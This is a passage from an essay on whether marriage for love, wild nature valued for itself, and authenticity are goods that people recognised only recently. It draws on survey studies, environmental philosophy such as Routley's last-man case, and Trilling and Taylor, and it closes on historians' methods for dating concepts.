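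That changed quickly. When researchers asked students again in 1976, 80% of the women and 86% of the men said no, and by 1984 the figure was about 85% for both. Coontz argues that women who depended on a husband for their income and legal standing had to be more calculating, and that men were free to be romantic sooner. Her explanation fits the timing, and it suggests that the undecided women of 1967 may have valued love as much as younger women later did but been unable to insist on it.

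*The Importance of Love as a Basis of Marriage*, a follow-up to Kephart with 4,245 students over 16 years, found that after the earlier rise, love's importance to men as a reason for entering a marriage had declined a little. Both sexes still rated it as important, women slightly more than men. The students were less sure that a couple needs love to stay married.

In *Love and Marriage in Eleven Cultures*, Levine and colleagues (1995) asked students in eleven countries Kephart's question of whether they would marry without love. About half of those in India and Pakistan said they would, compared with roughly 4% in the United States and Brazil. Students in individualistic countries gave love much more weight. Wealth does not explain the whole pattern, because Brazilians and Mexicans answered much as Americans and Australians did. The students in India and Pakistan were probably more Westernized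 than most people their age, so the gap between whole populations may have been wider. Indian students who said yes may still have hoped for love, since many families there expect it to grow after the wedding.

### Are chosen marriages happier?

The evidence is mixed on whether people who chose their spouse are happier with the result. In *Love Components in Free-Choice and Arranged Marriages Among Five Non-Western Populations*, Sorokowski, Groyecka-Bernard and colleagues (2024) interviewed 598 married people in Nigeria, Kenya, Tanzania, Bolivia and the Indian Himalayas. They asked who had chosen the spouse and used 16 questions to measure intimacy, passion and commitment on a scale from 1 to 3. With all five groups combined, scores did not differ significantly between free-choice and arranged marriages.

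The results differed by group. Among the Bhotiya of the Himalayas, people who had chosen their spouses reported more intimacy and passion than people in arranged marriages. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, people who had chosen their spouses reported more intimacy and commitment. But among the Meru of Tanzania, where all the participants were women, wives in arranged marriages reported more intimacy and passion. The researchers found no reliable difference among the Igbo of Nigeria or the Kimeru of Kenya.

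Sorokowski and colleagues also looked at the old saying that love matches start hot and grow cold while arranged marriages do the reverse. The sociologist Robert Blood had found some support for it in Japan, but Xu Xiaohe and Martin Whyte later contradicted him with data from China. Among the Bhotiya, intimacy differed only in marriages that had lasted more than about ten years, where it was higher among couples who had chosen each other, the opposite of the saying. The gap was tiny. Average intimacy was 2.99 out of 3 in chosen marriages and 2.94 in arranged ones, and every Bhotiya participant gave the top score for commitment, which left the scales little room to detect differences.

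Studies of Indians in the United States have not found better outcomes in chosen marriages either. *Relationship outcomes in Indian-American love-based and arranged marriages* (2012) compared 28 people in arranged marriages with 30 in love matches and found no differences. *How Love Emerges in Arranged Marriages* (Epstein, Pandit and Thakar, 2013) cites a 2008 study in which Indians in arranged marriages in the United States were substantially more satisfied than Americans in love marriages, but those two groups differ in many ways besides how they met their spouses.

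The whole literature has that problem, because nobody assigns people to arranged or chosen marriages at random. In Nepal, families often support couples differently depending on how they married. A participant quoted in *Socioeconomic benefits and limited parent–offspring disagreement in arranged marriages in Nepal* said that a woman who finds her own husband cannot take her troubles to her family, "because you are the one who chose him". If she is less satisfied, the cause may be her relatives' resentment and not her choice. Many marriages also fit neither category. *Arranged and non-arranged marriages have similar reproductive outcomes in Nepal* reports that parents had arranged 36.9% of the marriages in its sample, women had chosen their own husbands in 39.6%, and parents and daughters had chosen together in 23.5%. The women in arranged marriages were also, on average, more than eight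 years older than those who had chosen for themselves.

The studies undermine one argument for the love match, that other marriages are bound to be loveless. They provide much less evidence about forced marriage, since many people in arranged marriages had agreed to the match. They also can't settle whether choosing one's spouse is good for its own sake, because they measure satisfaction, which is only a possible result of choosing. Suppose two women are equally happy with equally kind husbands and would score the same on a survey, but one chose her husband and the other had no say. Anyone who thinks choice is an intrinsic good, whether on its own or as a part of freedom, has to hold that the first woman's life is better in that respect.

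## How did wilderness come to be valued for itself?

Unlike privacy and marriage for love, which are goods in people's lives, wild nature might be good even where there are no people. That would make it a much stranger addition to a list of goods. The historian Roderick Nash's *Wilderness and the American Mind* (1967) is the best-known account of how wilderness came to be valued. The literary scholar Marjorie Hope Nicolson had already told a similar story about mountains in *Mountain Gloom and Mountain Glory* (1959). In both books, people come to love landscapes that their ancestors had feared or found ugly.

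### The standard story

Accounts of how wilderness came to be valued usually start with the Bible, where the word "wilderness" appears nearly 300 times. Stankey explains in *Beyond the Campfire's Light* that it typically meant dry, empty country where people struggled to survive. The Israelites wandered there for forty years as a punishment, and Satan tempted Jesus there. English settlers carried these associations to America. William Bradford, who arrived on the *Mayflower* in 1620, described "a hideous and desolate wilderness", and the Puritan preacher Cotton Mather warned that it held dragons and "Droves of Devils". Manning (1989) adds in *The Nature of America* that the Puritans considered clearing the land a Christian duty.

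Nicolson studied English writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. One of her central figures, the clergyman Thomas Burnet, argued in the 1680s that God had made the earth smooth and that mountains were wreckage from the Flood, yet the mountains' size plainly moved him. Nicolson thought people were beginning to feel an awe for vast things in nature that they had once reserved for God. Eighteenth-century philosophers such as Edmund Burke and Immanuel Kant analyzed this feeling as the sublime, a mixture of pleasure and terror in the presence of something immense or powerful.

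The terror gradually faded, as the environmental historian William Cronon shows in *The Trouble with Wilderness* (1995). William Wordsworth found the Alps frightening, and Henry David Thoreau found Mount Katahdin in Maine inhuman and unwelcoming when he climbed it in 1846. But John Muir, who reached California's Sierra Nevada in 1869, wrote that no description of heaven seemed half so fine. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that life on the frontier had made Americans independent and democratic, and that the frontier was now gone. Americans who believed him also had a patriotic reason to save some of the remaining wild land, which was becoming scarce.

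The first parks were created mainly for purposes other than preserving wilderness, so they do not date the change. According to Stankey, Congress created Yellowstone National Park in 1872 to keep the area's "curiosities", such as its hot springs and geysers, out of private hands. New York State set aside the Adirondack forests in 1885 mainly to protect its water supply.

The fight over Hetch Hetchy is better evidence. San Francisco wanted to dam this valley in Yosemite National Park for water. Gifford Pinchot, the first head of the US Forest Service, wanted the nation to develop its resources efficiently for the public good. Muir replied that one might as well "dam for water tanks the people's cathedrals and churches". Congress approved the dam in 1913, but opponents across the country had fought it for years. In Cronon's view, such opposition would have been unthinkable fifty years earlier,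 when few people would have questioned putting a "wasteland" to use.

The Forest Service created the first official wilderness area, the Gila in New Mexico, in 1924. Aldo Leopold, a forester who later became a leading writer on conservation, had pressed for land without roads because cars were filling the parks. The Wilderness Act of 1964 protected such areas under federal law. It defines wilderness as land "untrammeled by man, where man himself is a visitor who does not remain".

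The Act initially protected 54 areas covering 9.1 million acres, according to Wilderness Connect's *Fast Facts*. By 2026 there were more than 800 areas covering over 111 million acres (Wilderness Connect, *National Wilderness Preservation System*, 2026), or about 5% of the United States. More than half of the increase came from a single 1980 law about Alaska, so the total partly reflects how much roadless land Alaska had. Protection can also shrink, and Merino (2026), in *Trump moves to end protections for nearly 45M acres of national forests*, describes a Forest Service proposal to rescind a separate 2001 rule that protects roadless forest.

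### For people or for its own sake?

People can value a wild place because it gives them exercise, quiet, clean water or a sense of awe. They can also value it as an intrinsic good, which means thinking it good that the place exists whether or not anyone benefits. Even if awe is good for its own sake, people who value a mountain only for the awe it inspires are valuing it as a means to something good in a human life.

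Most of the standard story concerns benefits to people. Turner cared about the American character, and Muir's comparison was to a cathedral, a place where people worship. Muir also held that people need beauty as they need bread. Cronon points out that Muir proposed building the dam in the gentler foothill valleys, which suggests he was defending magnificent scenery more than wild land as such. The Wilderness Act lists six public purposes: "recreational, scenic, scientific, educational, conservation, and historical use". All of them are uses, though "conservation" might cover more than human benefit.

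Some of the same people went further. Thoreau wrote that "every creature is better alive than dead, men and moose and pine trees", and Muir sometimes spoke of the rights of nonhuman nature. Manning cites an estimate that only 6 to 15% of Americans had ever visited a designated wilderness. Supporters who never go must value it for something other than visiting it, though that could still be a human benefit, such as the comfort of knowing that they or their children could go one day.

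The value of wilderness to its visitors can conflict with its value in itself. Parker (2026), in *A wilderness sell-off by any other name*, objects to a 2025 law that lets climbers drill permanent anchors into cliffs in wilderness areas. Climbers love the cliffs too, and the anchors help more of them enjoy the climb. Someone who thinks a wild cliff is good in itself has a reason to leave it unmarked even if every visitor would prefer the anchors.

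### The last man

Since wild places usually benefit somebody, it is hard to tell whether people value them for themselves or for those benefits. In *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973), the philosopher Richard Routley, who later changed his surname to Sylvan, described a case without the benefits. He began with a principle he considered central to Western ethics: people may do what they wish as long as they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably. He called this "basic (human) chauvinism".

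Suppose that one person has survived the collapse of the world, and no people will live after him. He painlessly destroys every living thing he can, animal or plant. He harms no other person, so the principle permits what he does. Routley thought that the man was clearly behaving badly, and that seeing this did not require unusual values. If he was right, the principle is false, or at least needs another condition.

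One could add a ban on pointless destruction, which someone who regards human beings as stewards of the earth would want anyway. Routley therefore described a large last generation who know that radiation has made them sterile. They humanely kill all the wild animals, farm all the arable land, and replace the forests with quarries and plantations. They do this for ordinary reasons, such as meeting their needs or keeping everyone employed. A steward whose job is to make the land productive might even approve, but Routley thought that these people, too, act wrongly. Their case is also a better test of the value of wildness, because plenty of plants are still growing at the end but hardly any of them are wild.

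If the man in the first case acts wrongly, it cannot be because he deprives other present or future people of something useful, since there are no others. But it does not follow that trees have intrinsic value, and Lamb (2018) notes in *The Last Man* that nothing in the 1973 presentation explicitly requires that conclusion. Routley briefly considered a weaker repair, which would forbid acts that would harm other people if they were there, but thought it inadequate. McShane reports in an overview of the field that early environmental ethicists went further, arguing that explaining the wrong requires a value in nature that does not depend on human beings or their interests.

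Others look for the explanation in the person who does the destroying. Altshuler considers views that derive the limits on what we may do to nature from features of human beings, and Thomas Hill sees environmental destruction as a failure of humility. We can test such explanations by imagining a case with no vandal, as G. E. Moore did in 1903, seventy years before Routley. Moore was answering the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who had written that no one would consider it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Moore imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist.

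By 1912, Lamb recounts, Moore had changed his mind and thought that nothing is intrinsically good unless it contains some feeling or consciousness. Moore was a careful philosopher and still reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of case, so a reader's first reaction to it is weak evidence.

The last man also kills animals. Someone may object to the killing because death deprives a deer of the rest of its life, and yet see nothing wrong in the loss of an unseen forest. If only plants, rocks and rivers were left for the man to destroy, many readers would probably be less sure that he did wrong.

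Sidgwick is more useful to the argument from past omissions than an author who just left something off a list, because he considered whether unseen natural beauty has value and denied that it does. Aristotle likewise concluded in the *Politics* that nature made plants and animals for the sake of human beings. The evidence that earlier thinkers rejected the good is therefore better for wilderness than for privacy, but philosophers still disagree about whether those thinkers were wrong.

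### Cronon and Guha on people and wilderness

In a 1995 essay, Cronon calls wilderness "quite profoundly a human creation". He begins by noting that opinion of it reversed within about a century, although the mountains stayed the same. The first places Americans chose for national parks closely matched the eighteenth-century idea of sublime scenery, with its peaks, chasms and waterfalls. No swamp became a national park until the Everglades in the 1940s. Wilderness's admirers were mostly well-off city people, and Cronon remarks that country people knew too much about working the land to regard unworked land as their ideal.

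Native Americans had lived on the land that became parks and wilderness areas. The movement to protect these places followed closely on the last wars against Native Americans, whom the government forced onto reservations. Tourists could then imagine they were seeing the continent in its original state, although the land was, in Cronon's words, "uninhabited as never before". The Blackfeet gave up part of what became Glacier National Park by a treaty that let them keep hunting there, but they still faced accusations of poaching when Cronon wrote.

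Cronon wrote that the nonhuman world is "far from being merely our own invention" and that large tracts of it deserve protection. But he objected to the belief that nature is real only where people are absent, because it encourages people to neglect the places where they live. He argued that a tree in a garden deserves as much respect as one in an ancient forest, since both have a life apart from ours.

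His reply is sound but limited. A culture can teach people to notice something real or to imagine something that is not there, and the history of a belief does not show which has happened. But his history does count against one form of the belief. If people valued American wilderness because they thought no human had ever changed it, they were often wrong about the land. Valuing living things that go on without human direction does not depend on that mistake.

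The Wilderness Act does not depend on the mistake either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *American Wilderness Philosophy* explains that the Act's word "untrammeled" means unrestrained, not untouched. In 1975 Congress designated as wilderness many areas in the eastern states that people had altered considerably.

The Indian historian Ramachandra Guha had made a different criticism in 1989. He argued that American radicals' focus on wilderness had little to do with overconsumption and militarization, which he saw as the roots of the environmental crisis. In India, Western organizations helped set up tiger reserves that displaced poor villagers who depended on the forests for their living, and the reserves mainly benefited wealthy visitors.

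Robin Attfield, who reprinted both Guha's article and Routley's in *The Ethics of the Environment*, notes that one could fault Guha for considering only human interests, but accepts the point that people should not end one form of oppression by starting another. Guha's criticism is compatible with tigers and forests having intrinsic value, but it shows that such value would not settle who should bear the burden of protecting them. Routley treated the forced displacement of peoples who stand in the way of industry as an obvious wrong, and compared the slaughter of the last blue whales to it. In Guha's examples, people are displaced for conservation. Protection does not always require displacement. The 1980 Alaska law allowed Native people and others who lived off the land to continue many of their activities inside wilderness areas.

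### Is the love of wild places new?

The historian Dawn Hollis has persistently criticized Nicolson's story. In *Mountain Gloom and Mountain Glory*, an article named after Nicolson's book, she asks who first claimed that earlier people disliked mountains. One was Wordsworth, in an 1844 letter opposing a railway into the Lake District. He argued that the taste for such scenery was recent and had to be cultivated, so bringing in crowds of poor townspeople would do them no good. Later, the British climbers of the Alpine Club told much the same story, with themselves as the people who finally loved mountains properly. Hollis concludes that the real novelty was modern enthusiasts' belief that they were "unique in recognising the glory of mountains".

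Her evidence includes people whom the story misrepresents. Wordsworth cited the diarist John Evelyn as a traveler who found the Alps merely terrible. But Evelyn had crossed a pass there in bad weather, and in 1644 he thought the view from the top of Mount Amiata in Tuscany was one of the most pleasant he had ever seen. In the 1540s the Swiss naturalist Conrad Gesner resolved to climb a new mountain every year.

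A story may be true even if the people telling it have a motive, and a few happy climbers do not show what most people felt. One Hundred Mountains' *dispelling mountain gloom* (2017) agrees with Hollis that "gloom" is a misleading label for everything before the modern period, but argues that something did change. Mapmakers had marked the Matterhorn since about 1545, but the first full portrait of it dates from 1806. Perhaps Europeans seldom bothered to go and look at mountains, rather than hating them.

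Chinese poets were writing about the beauty of wild country more than 1,300 years before the European Romantics. Xie Lingyun (385–433), an aristocrat and official, is the best-known early master of "mountains and waters" poetry, which describes steep paths, gorges and changing light in close detail. According to his official biography, he once set out with several hundred followers, who cut a way through the forest. He found beauty and spiritual insight in wild country, but he also asked permission to drain a lake and turn it into fields. The local governor refused because people depended on what they caught there.

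The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the modern love of wilderness as entirely new, and also against concluding from some admiring lines in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, the Vedas or the Psalms that nothing changed. Nash leans toward the first error when he writes that people "widely hated and feared" wilderness until quite recently. Asking why people admired wild places makes both errors easier to avoid. Evelyn, Gesner and Xie all enjoyed such places, so the enjoyment is old, but it is not evidence that they valued places nobody would ever enjoy.

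The Bible comes closer to that idea. Psalm 104 celebrates lions and rock badgers, which were dangerous or useless to people, as part of God's creation. In the Book of Job, God speaks of sending rain "on the wilderness, wherein there is no man". In these passages, the worth of wild nature depends on God but not on human use. Ancient readers could therefore think it was good apart from its benefits to people, even if few drew practical conclusions. The newer steps were to defend this value without appealing to God, as Moore and Routley did, and to protect large areas by law.

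### Wild nature in law

International documents have endorsed intrinsic value in general terms. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) states that every form of life deserves respect "regardless of its worth to man", and the preamble to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity mentions the "intrinsic value of biological diversity". But the charter is not binding, and a preamble creates no duties of its own. New Zealand had already written the idea into law in its National Parks Act of 1980, which preserves parks both "for their intrinsic worth" and for the public's enjoyment.

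In 1972, the American law professor Christopher Stone made a more radical proposal, to give natural places legal standing so that someone could go to court on their behalf without showing harm to a person. The same year, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Sierra Club, which Muir had helped to found, could not challenge a planned ski resort in a California valley because it had not claimed that the resort would injure its members. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that the valley itself should be able to sue.

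Other countries have since adopted versions of the idea. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature, and in 2021 its Constitutional Court relied on them to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. Colombia's Constitutional Court recognized the Atrato River as a holder of rights in 2016, in a case that riverside communities had brought over pollution from mining. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Some attempts have failed. A court in northern India declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons in 2017, but India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, approved a bill of rights for Lake Erie, and a federal judge struck it down the next year.

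Legal standing does not prove that lawmakers think a river is good in itself. Companies have long been legal persons, and hardly anyone thinks a company is good in itself. The Colombian court also reasoned partly from the rights of the people who lived beside the Atrato. Conversely, Routley thought we could have duties concerning a tree without the tree having any rights.

New Zealand's Te Urewera Act of 2014 made Te Urewera, a large forest that had been a national park, a legal person, and protects it partly "for its intrinsic worth". The forest is the homeland of the Tūhoe, a Māori people who had lost much of it to the government. They now help to govern it through a board that acts in its name, so in this case legal recognition of the forest came with more authority for the people who live there. The Tūhoe had regarded Te Urewera as a living being long before New Zealand law made it a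 person.

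## Is being true to oneself a modern ideal?

Authenticity, the ideal of being true to oneself, can only be good in the life of a person, whereas a wilderness might be good even if no one ever saw it. The best-known historians of authenticity think that Europeans first took up the ideal in the late eighteenth century. An obvious objection is that in *Hamlet*, written around 1600, the courtier Polonius already tells his son "to thine own self be true".

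### Sincerity and authenticity

In *Sincerity and Authenticity*, the American literary critic Lionel Trilling (1972) argues that being true to oneself changed from an instrumental good to an intrinsic one. Polonius recommends it as a means to honesty with other people, since a man who is true to himself cannot then be false to anyone else. Trilling calls this older ideal sincerity, a match between what people profess and what they feel. People who hold the later ideal, authenticity, think they owe it to themselves to be true to themselves, whether or not anyone else benefits.

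Trilling thought that sincerity was itself fairly new. The word entered English in the early sixteenth century and at first mainly described things, so "sincere wine" was wine nobody had watered down or doctored. More people were then leaving the class they were born into, so they had more to gain by pretending to be what they were not, and Elizabethan plays are full of disguises and impostors. He thought it made no sense to ask whether heroes like Achilles or Beowulf were sincere, since they "neither have nor lack sincerity". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed that ancient philosophers had no exact equivalent of the concept.

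Achilles is a poor example, though. In book 9 of the *Iliad* he says that a man who hides one thing in his heart and says another is as hateful to him as the gates of Hades. Homer's audience evidently understood insincerity and could despise it. Trilling's claim is more plausible if he means that Achilles never worries whether he has correctly identified his own feelings.

Trilling wrote that authenticity involves "a more strenuous moral experience" than sincerity and a less friendly view of society. A servant who doesn't pretend to be anything else is sincere, but if he seeks authenticity he may conclude that being a servant was never who he really was. By 1807 the German philosopher Hegel was mocking sincerity as "the heroism of dumb service", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014).

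### Rousseau's inner voice and Herder's measure

In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1991) traces the philosophical history of this ideal, starting with eighteenth-century writers who held that people have a moral sense, a feeling for right and wrong. They argued against the view that morality is a matter of calculating consequences, especially God's rewards and punishments. For them, this inner voice mattered because it told people how to act.

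People then came to value being in touch with this inner voice for its own sake. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote of a voice of nature within us, which we usually cannot hear because we depend on other people and care too much about what they think. He saw recovering contact with it as both moral salvation and a source of joy. Taylor suspects that Rousseau was popular partly because he put into words something that was already happening. Rousseau's novel *The New Heloise* (1761), about how people suffer when they suppress their deepest motives, went through at least 70 editions before 1800.

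The German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder added that each person has his or her own "measure", an original way of being human. This goes well beyond Rousseau, whose voice of nature could be the same in everyone. If Herder is right, someone who models his life on another person's, even a saint's, has missed the point of his own. Taylor thinks that before the late eighteenth century no one gave the differences between people this kind of moral significance.

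Herder's idea also explains why authenticity and self-expression tend to go together. If there is no model to follow, people can discover what they could be only through what they say, what they make or how they live. Taylor notes that from about 1800 people began to treat the artist as the best example of a human being, because artists discover themselves by creating something new. John Stuart Mill later based his defense of liberty partly on the value of individuality.

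### Older advice to follow one's own nature

Taylor's "no one" is too strong. In *On Duties* (44 BC), the Roman statesman Cicero advised people to follow their own nature rather than imitate other people's, as long as this does not conflict with the nature all humans share. His example was Cato, who killed himself rather than submit to Julius Caesar. Cicero thought Cato's exceptionally stern character made this right for him, and that it might have been wrong for other men in the same position, so a difference in character alone could make a moral difference.

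Cicero still wanted less than Herder did. He compared people to actors, who pick the parts that suit them best, and he admired a consistent life. He did not suggest that everyone's part is unique, or that finding it takes a struggle against society.

Other famous precedents are less like the modern ideal. The *Bhagavad Gita* teaches that it is better to do one's own duty badly than another's well, but a person's duty there depends largely on his class. The Greek maxim "know thyself", inscribed at Delphi, probably warned visitors to remember that they were only mortal.

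### When did people become individuals?

Historians have argued for much longer about the related question of when Europeans began to think of themselves as individuals. The Swiss historian Jacob Burckhardt gave the classic answer in *Civilization of the Renaissance in Italy* (1860). Medieval people, he wrote, were aware of themselves "only through some general category", such as a family, a party or a people, and Italians were the first to stop seeing themselves this way. But he thought something similar had happened earlier among the ancient Greeks and the Arabs. Kempshall (2025), a medievalist, calls Burckhardt's picture of the Middle Ages a caricature, and points out that Burckhardt made exceptions for a few remarkable people, such as the philosophers Peter Abelard and Roger Bacon.

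In 1972 the British historian Colin Morris moved the date back to between 1050 and 1200. The Guardian's *Colin Morris, 1928-2021* lists his evidence: the first flowering of autobiography in the West, private confession, a new relationship with God and the saints, and new ways of writing about human love.

Caroline Walker Bynum, an American medievalist, questioned this in *Did the Twelfth Century Discover the Individual?* (1980). She argued, according to Walubita's *Medieval Perceptions of the Individual and the Imitation of Models*, that twelfth-century religious writers looked inward to learn about God, because they believed he had made the self in his own image. The monk Guibert of Nogent wrote, "I seek knowledge of you through knowledge of myself". These writers then tried to become more like God by imitating people who already resembled him. Guibert tells of a count, Evrard, who gave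 up his riches after the example of a nobleman named Thibaud, and he hoped that his readers would follow Evrard.

In his reply, *Individualism in Twelfth-Century Religion. Some Further Reflections* (1980), Morris concedes that it would be absurd to look for nineteenth-century individualism among Cistercian monks. He was asking whether the period had a respect for individuality that the previous five hundred years had largely lacked. Bynum's evidence does not refute this more modest claim, but the claim does little to push back the date of authenticity. In *The autobiography of Abelard and medieval individualism*, Bagge (1993) examined one of the best early candidates for a modern self and largely sided with those who prefer a later date. He found that Abelard does not describe his disasters as giving him a new understanding of who he was, and puts little emphasis on thinking for himself against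 those around him.

Bynum's point about models seems to me decisive for dating the ideal, because imitation is exactly what Herder ruled out.

The count did well by medieval standards when he copied a saint, but by Herder's standards he should have been original. People were therefore looking inward long before they believed that what they found there should be original.

Between the two, people grew more interested in themselves as individuals. Trilling describes Europeans of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries writing autobiographies, painting self-portraits, buying better mirrors and spending more time in private rooms. Religion was still often the motive. He notes that the first English autobiographies were mostly by Protestants and mainly recorded their religious experiences. He also remarks that historians do not say whether privacy produced individuality or individuality required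 privacy.

### What the surveys measure

None of this shows how many people care about being true to themselves. The World Values Survey, which has interviewed people around the world since 1981, looks like the place to find out, because the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to measure what they called self-expression values. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), they gave people higher scores for five things:

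1. ranking free speech and a say in government above order and stable prices;
2. describing themselves as happy;
3. thinking that homosexuality can be justifiable;
4. having signed a petition, or being willing to;
5. believing that most people can be trusted.

From the early 1980s to about 2000, scores rose in nearly all rich democracies but fell in Russia and some other former communist countries, where the economy had collapsed. Inglehart and Welzel think this is because people who grow up taking survival for granted give more weight to freedom and quality of life. In the seventh wave of interviews, from 2017 to 2022, scores were still highest in the Nordic countries and their neighbors, and much lower in most of the Middle East and the former Soviet Union.

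But none of the five questions is about being true to oneself. Two measure trust and happiness, and the one about homosexuality measures tolerance of how other people live. Rousseau, who was often miserable and came to believe that his friends were plotting against him, would have scored low on at least trust and happiness. The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods also argued in 2016 that comparing countries' scores is risky, because the answers are not related to one another in the same way in every country.

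Welzel later built a different index, of "emancipative values". It leaves out happiness and trust, and includes, among other things, whether people think children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience. This comes closer to measuring whether people value authenticity, although a parent may want an independent child because independent people earn more. The surveys are good evidence that many societies have become more willing to let people live as they choose, but they don't reliably show that people think an authentic life is better. They also began two centuries too late to show when the ideal arose.

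### Standards nobody chose

Many critics think the spread of the ideal has been bad for us. The historian Christopher Lasch compared it to narcissism in 1979, and in 1987 the philosopher Allan Bloom complained that it had made young people's minds "narrower and flatter". The sociologist Daniel Bell feared that it would destroy the work ethic on which markets depend.

Taylor agrees with much of what critics such as Bloom and Lasch say about modern culture, but he denies that selfishness explains it. People have always neglected their children for their careers, he writes, but many now feel that they *ought* to pursue the career and that their lives would be wasted otherwise. They are trying to live up to a moral ideal, a picture of what they should want, not just what they do want. Braman, in *Epiphany and Authenticity*, stresses that Taylor thinks Bloom and Lasch missed this ideal.

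If being true to oneself is an ideal, people can misunderstand it, and Taylor argues that self-absorbed people do. To define myself, I have to pick out which of my differences from other people are significant. I may be the only person with exactly 3,732 hairs, but that isn't part of who I am. I also can't make something significant just by deciding that it is. If someone said that the most important thing in life was wiggling his toes in warm mud, we would ask him why, and any answer he gave could be wrong. So being true to oneself makes sense only against a background of things that matter whether or not one has chosen them, which Taylor calls a horizon.

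He applies this to a defense of homosexuality common when he wrote, which held that all sexual orientations are equally worthy because people freely choose them. He replies that if choice is what makes an orientation worthy, then orientation matters no more than a preference for blonds. Anyone who wants to show that gay relationships are as valuable as straight ones has to say what is good about them.

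Taylor's argument works well against the idea that choosing something is enough to make it good, but it leaves open where standards of what is good come from. A society's shared practices could supply them, since no single member chose those either. Taylor himself says he has shown only that some demands from beyond the self must matter, not which ones. Even this limited conclusion implies that a list of goods containing only authenticity would defeat itself, because there would be nothing worth being authentic about.

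### Is there a self to be true to?

Taylor's second argument is aimed at people who treat friends and lovers as aids to self-discovery and drop them when they stop helping. He says that we learn who we are by talking with the people who matter to us, and that we go on arguing with our parents in our heads after they have died. Someone who regards every relationship as temporary is therefore exploring "some modality of enjoyment" rather than an identity. Richard Rorty, reviewing *The Ethics of Authenticity*, agreed that being faithful to ourselves means being faithful to something we produced with many other people.

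The philosopher Bernard Williams reached a similar conclusion in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) by contrasting Rousseau with Denis Diderot. Rousseau assumed in his *Confessions* that if he reported his feelings honestly, readers would see a single, coherent character. Williams doubted that honest reports of one's feelings would reveal such a stable character. Diderot's dialogue *Rameau's Nephew* features a man who says whatever he feels, but his feelings change from minute to minute, so nobody could say what he really believes.

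Williams thought everyone's mind is somewhat like the nephew's, and that other people help to steady it. If I tell a friend I believe something, she may rely on it, so I have a reason to make up my mind and stick to it. After enough of this, I have settled beliefs and commitments. If Williams is right, Polonius had the order partly backwards, since dealing honestly with others helps to create the self that one can then be true to.

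This also softens an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to several recent critics, that authenticity presupposes a "true self" hidden inside each of us. Williams's version needs only a self that people have partly put together over time. That makes the ideal less grand, because nobody on this view is uncovering an original nature present from birth.

A worse problem is that some people may be true to themselves and terrible. IAI's *Authenticity and Modernity* recounts Trilling's example of Kurtz, the ivory trader in Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, who goes to the Congo, finds out what he is capable of, and commits atrocities. Rousseau could reply that people are naturally good and society corrupts them, but that is hard to believe after Nietzsche and Freud. Taylor accepts that truth to oneself and justice to others are separate demands. His arguments give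 a careerist reasons to go home to his children, but they are less effective against Kurtz, whose fault is not triviality. If an ancient or medieval author left authenticity off his list because he distrusted what people would find inside themselves, he had not necessarily overlooked a good.

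## Can historians show that a good was new?

The recognition of authenticity as a good dates from 44 BC if Cicero's advice counts, and from the eighteenth century if only Herder's ideal does. The dates for privacy, the love match and wild nature vary as widely. Anyone who uses these goods as evidence that old lists were incomplete has to know in what sense historians have shown them to be new, and whether historians' methods can show this at all.

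### Words, concepts, practices and ideals

The word for a good, the concept, the practice and the ideal of having it for its own sake can each date from a different time. The word is the easiest to date because historians can search texts for it. A concept is a way of sorting things, such as treating some facts about a person as nobody else's business.

In *Language and Political Change*, the historian Quentin Skinner (1989) shows that a writer can have a concept without having a word for it. John Milton wanted *Paradise Lost* to attempt things that nobody had yet tried "in prose or rhyme". He clearly had the concept of originality and valued it, although the word "originality" entered English only after his death. Skinner adds that a society conscious of a concept will usually develop a vocabulary for discussing it. A missing word is therefore weak evidence that a single author lacked the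 concept, but stronger evidence that a society did if it went without the word for centuries.

People can also have the word without the concept. The Levellers, English radicals of the 1640s, had something very like our idea of citizenship, but as Liberty Matters' *Anachronism* (2019) points out, they seem to have kept the word "citizen" for members of town corporations. A historian who searched for "citizen" would find passages about those members and miss the ones that express the idea. Skinner's *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) warned against crediting writers with a doctrine because of a chance similarity in their terms. His example was Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who distinguished a ruler's executive role from the people's legislative one. Modern readers took this for the doctrine that liberty requires a separation of powers, but that doctrine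 rests on an argument about the fall of the Roman Republic that nobody made until some two centuries after Marsilius died.

Even a word is hard to date. The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives the earliest use its editors found, and they read some books much more thoroughly than others. The historian David Armitage notes that apparent bursts of new words come partly from the dictionary's heavy quotation of a few sources, such as Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene* in 1596 and the journal *Nature* in the 1970s.

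Practices can be evidence of a concept when words are missing. In seventeenth-century England, huge numbers of men who had never read Cicero spoke at parish meetings and held local office, and *Liberty Matters* treats this as evidence that "concepts can be conveyed in practices as well as in words". But one practice can fit several concepts. An Italian visitor in the late fifteenth century saw that the English sent their children away at the age of seven or nine to work in other households, and concluded that the parents did not love them. *Virginia Quarterly Review* compares his reasoning to that of the much more famous Philippe Ariès.

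### Ariès and the invention of childhood

The French historian Ariès argued in *Centuries of Childhood*, first published in French in 1960, that there was "no place for childhood in the medieval world". According to a summary in The New York Review of Books, he held that people before the seventeenth century saw a child as a small and inadequate adult.

He relied heavily on pictures. Until about the twelfth century, he wrote, artists did not portray childhood. In one miniature of the Gospel scene in which Jesus calls the little children to him, the painter depicted the children as eight men drawn on a smaller scale. By the seventeenth century, painters were making portraits of individual children who looked like children.

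Clothes seemed to confirm the change. Medieval children went straight from swaddling bands into small versions of what adults of their class wore. In the seventeenth century, well-off French families began to dress little boys in a long robe that no grown man wore. Girls still dressed like women, and Ariès accepted the implication that boys had a childhood before girls did.

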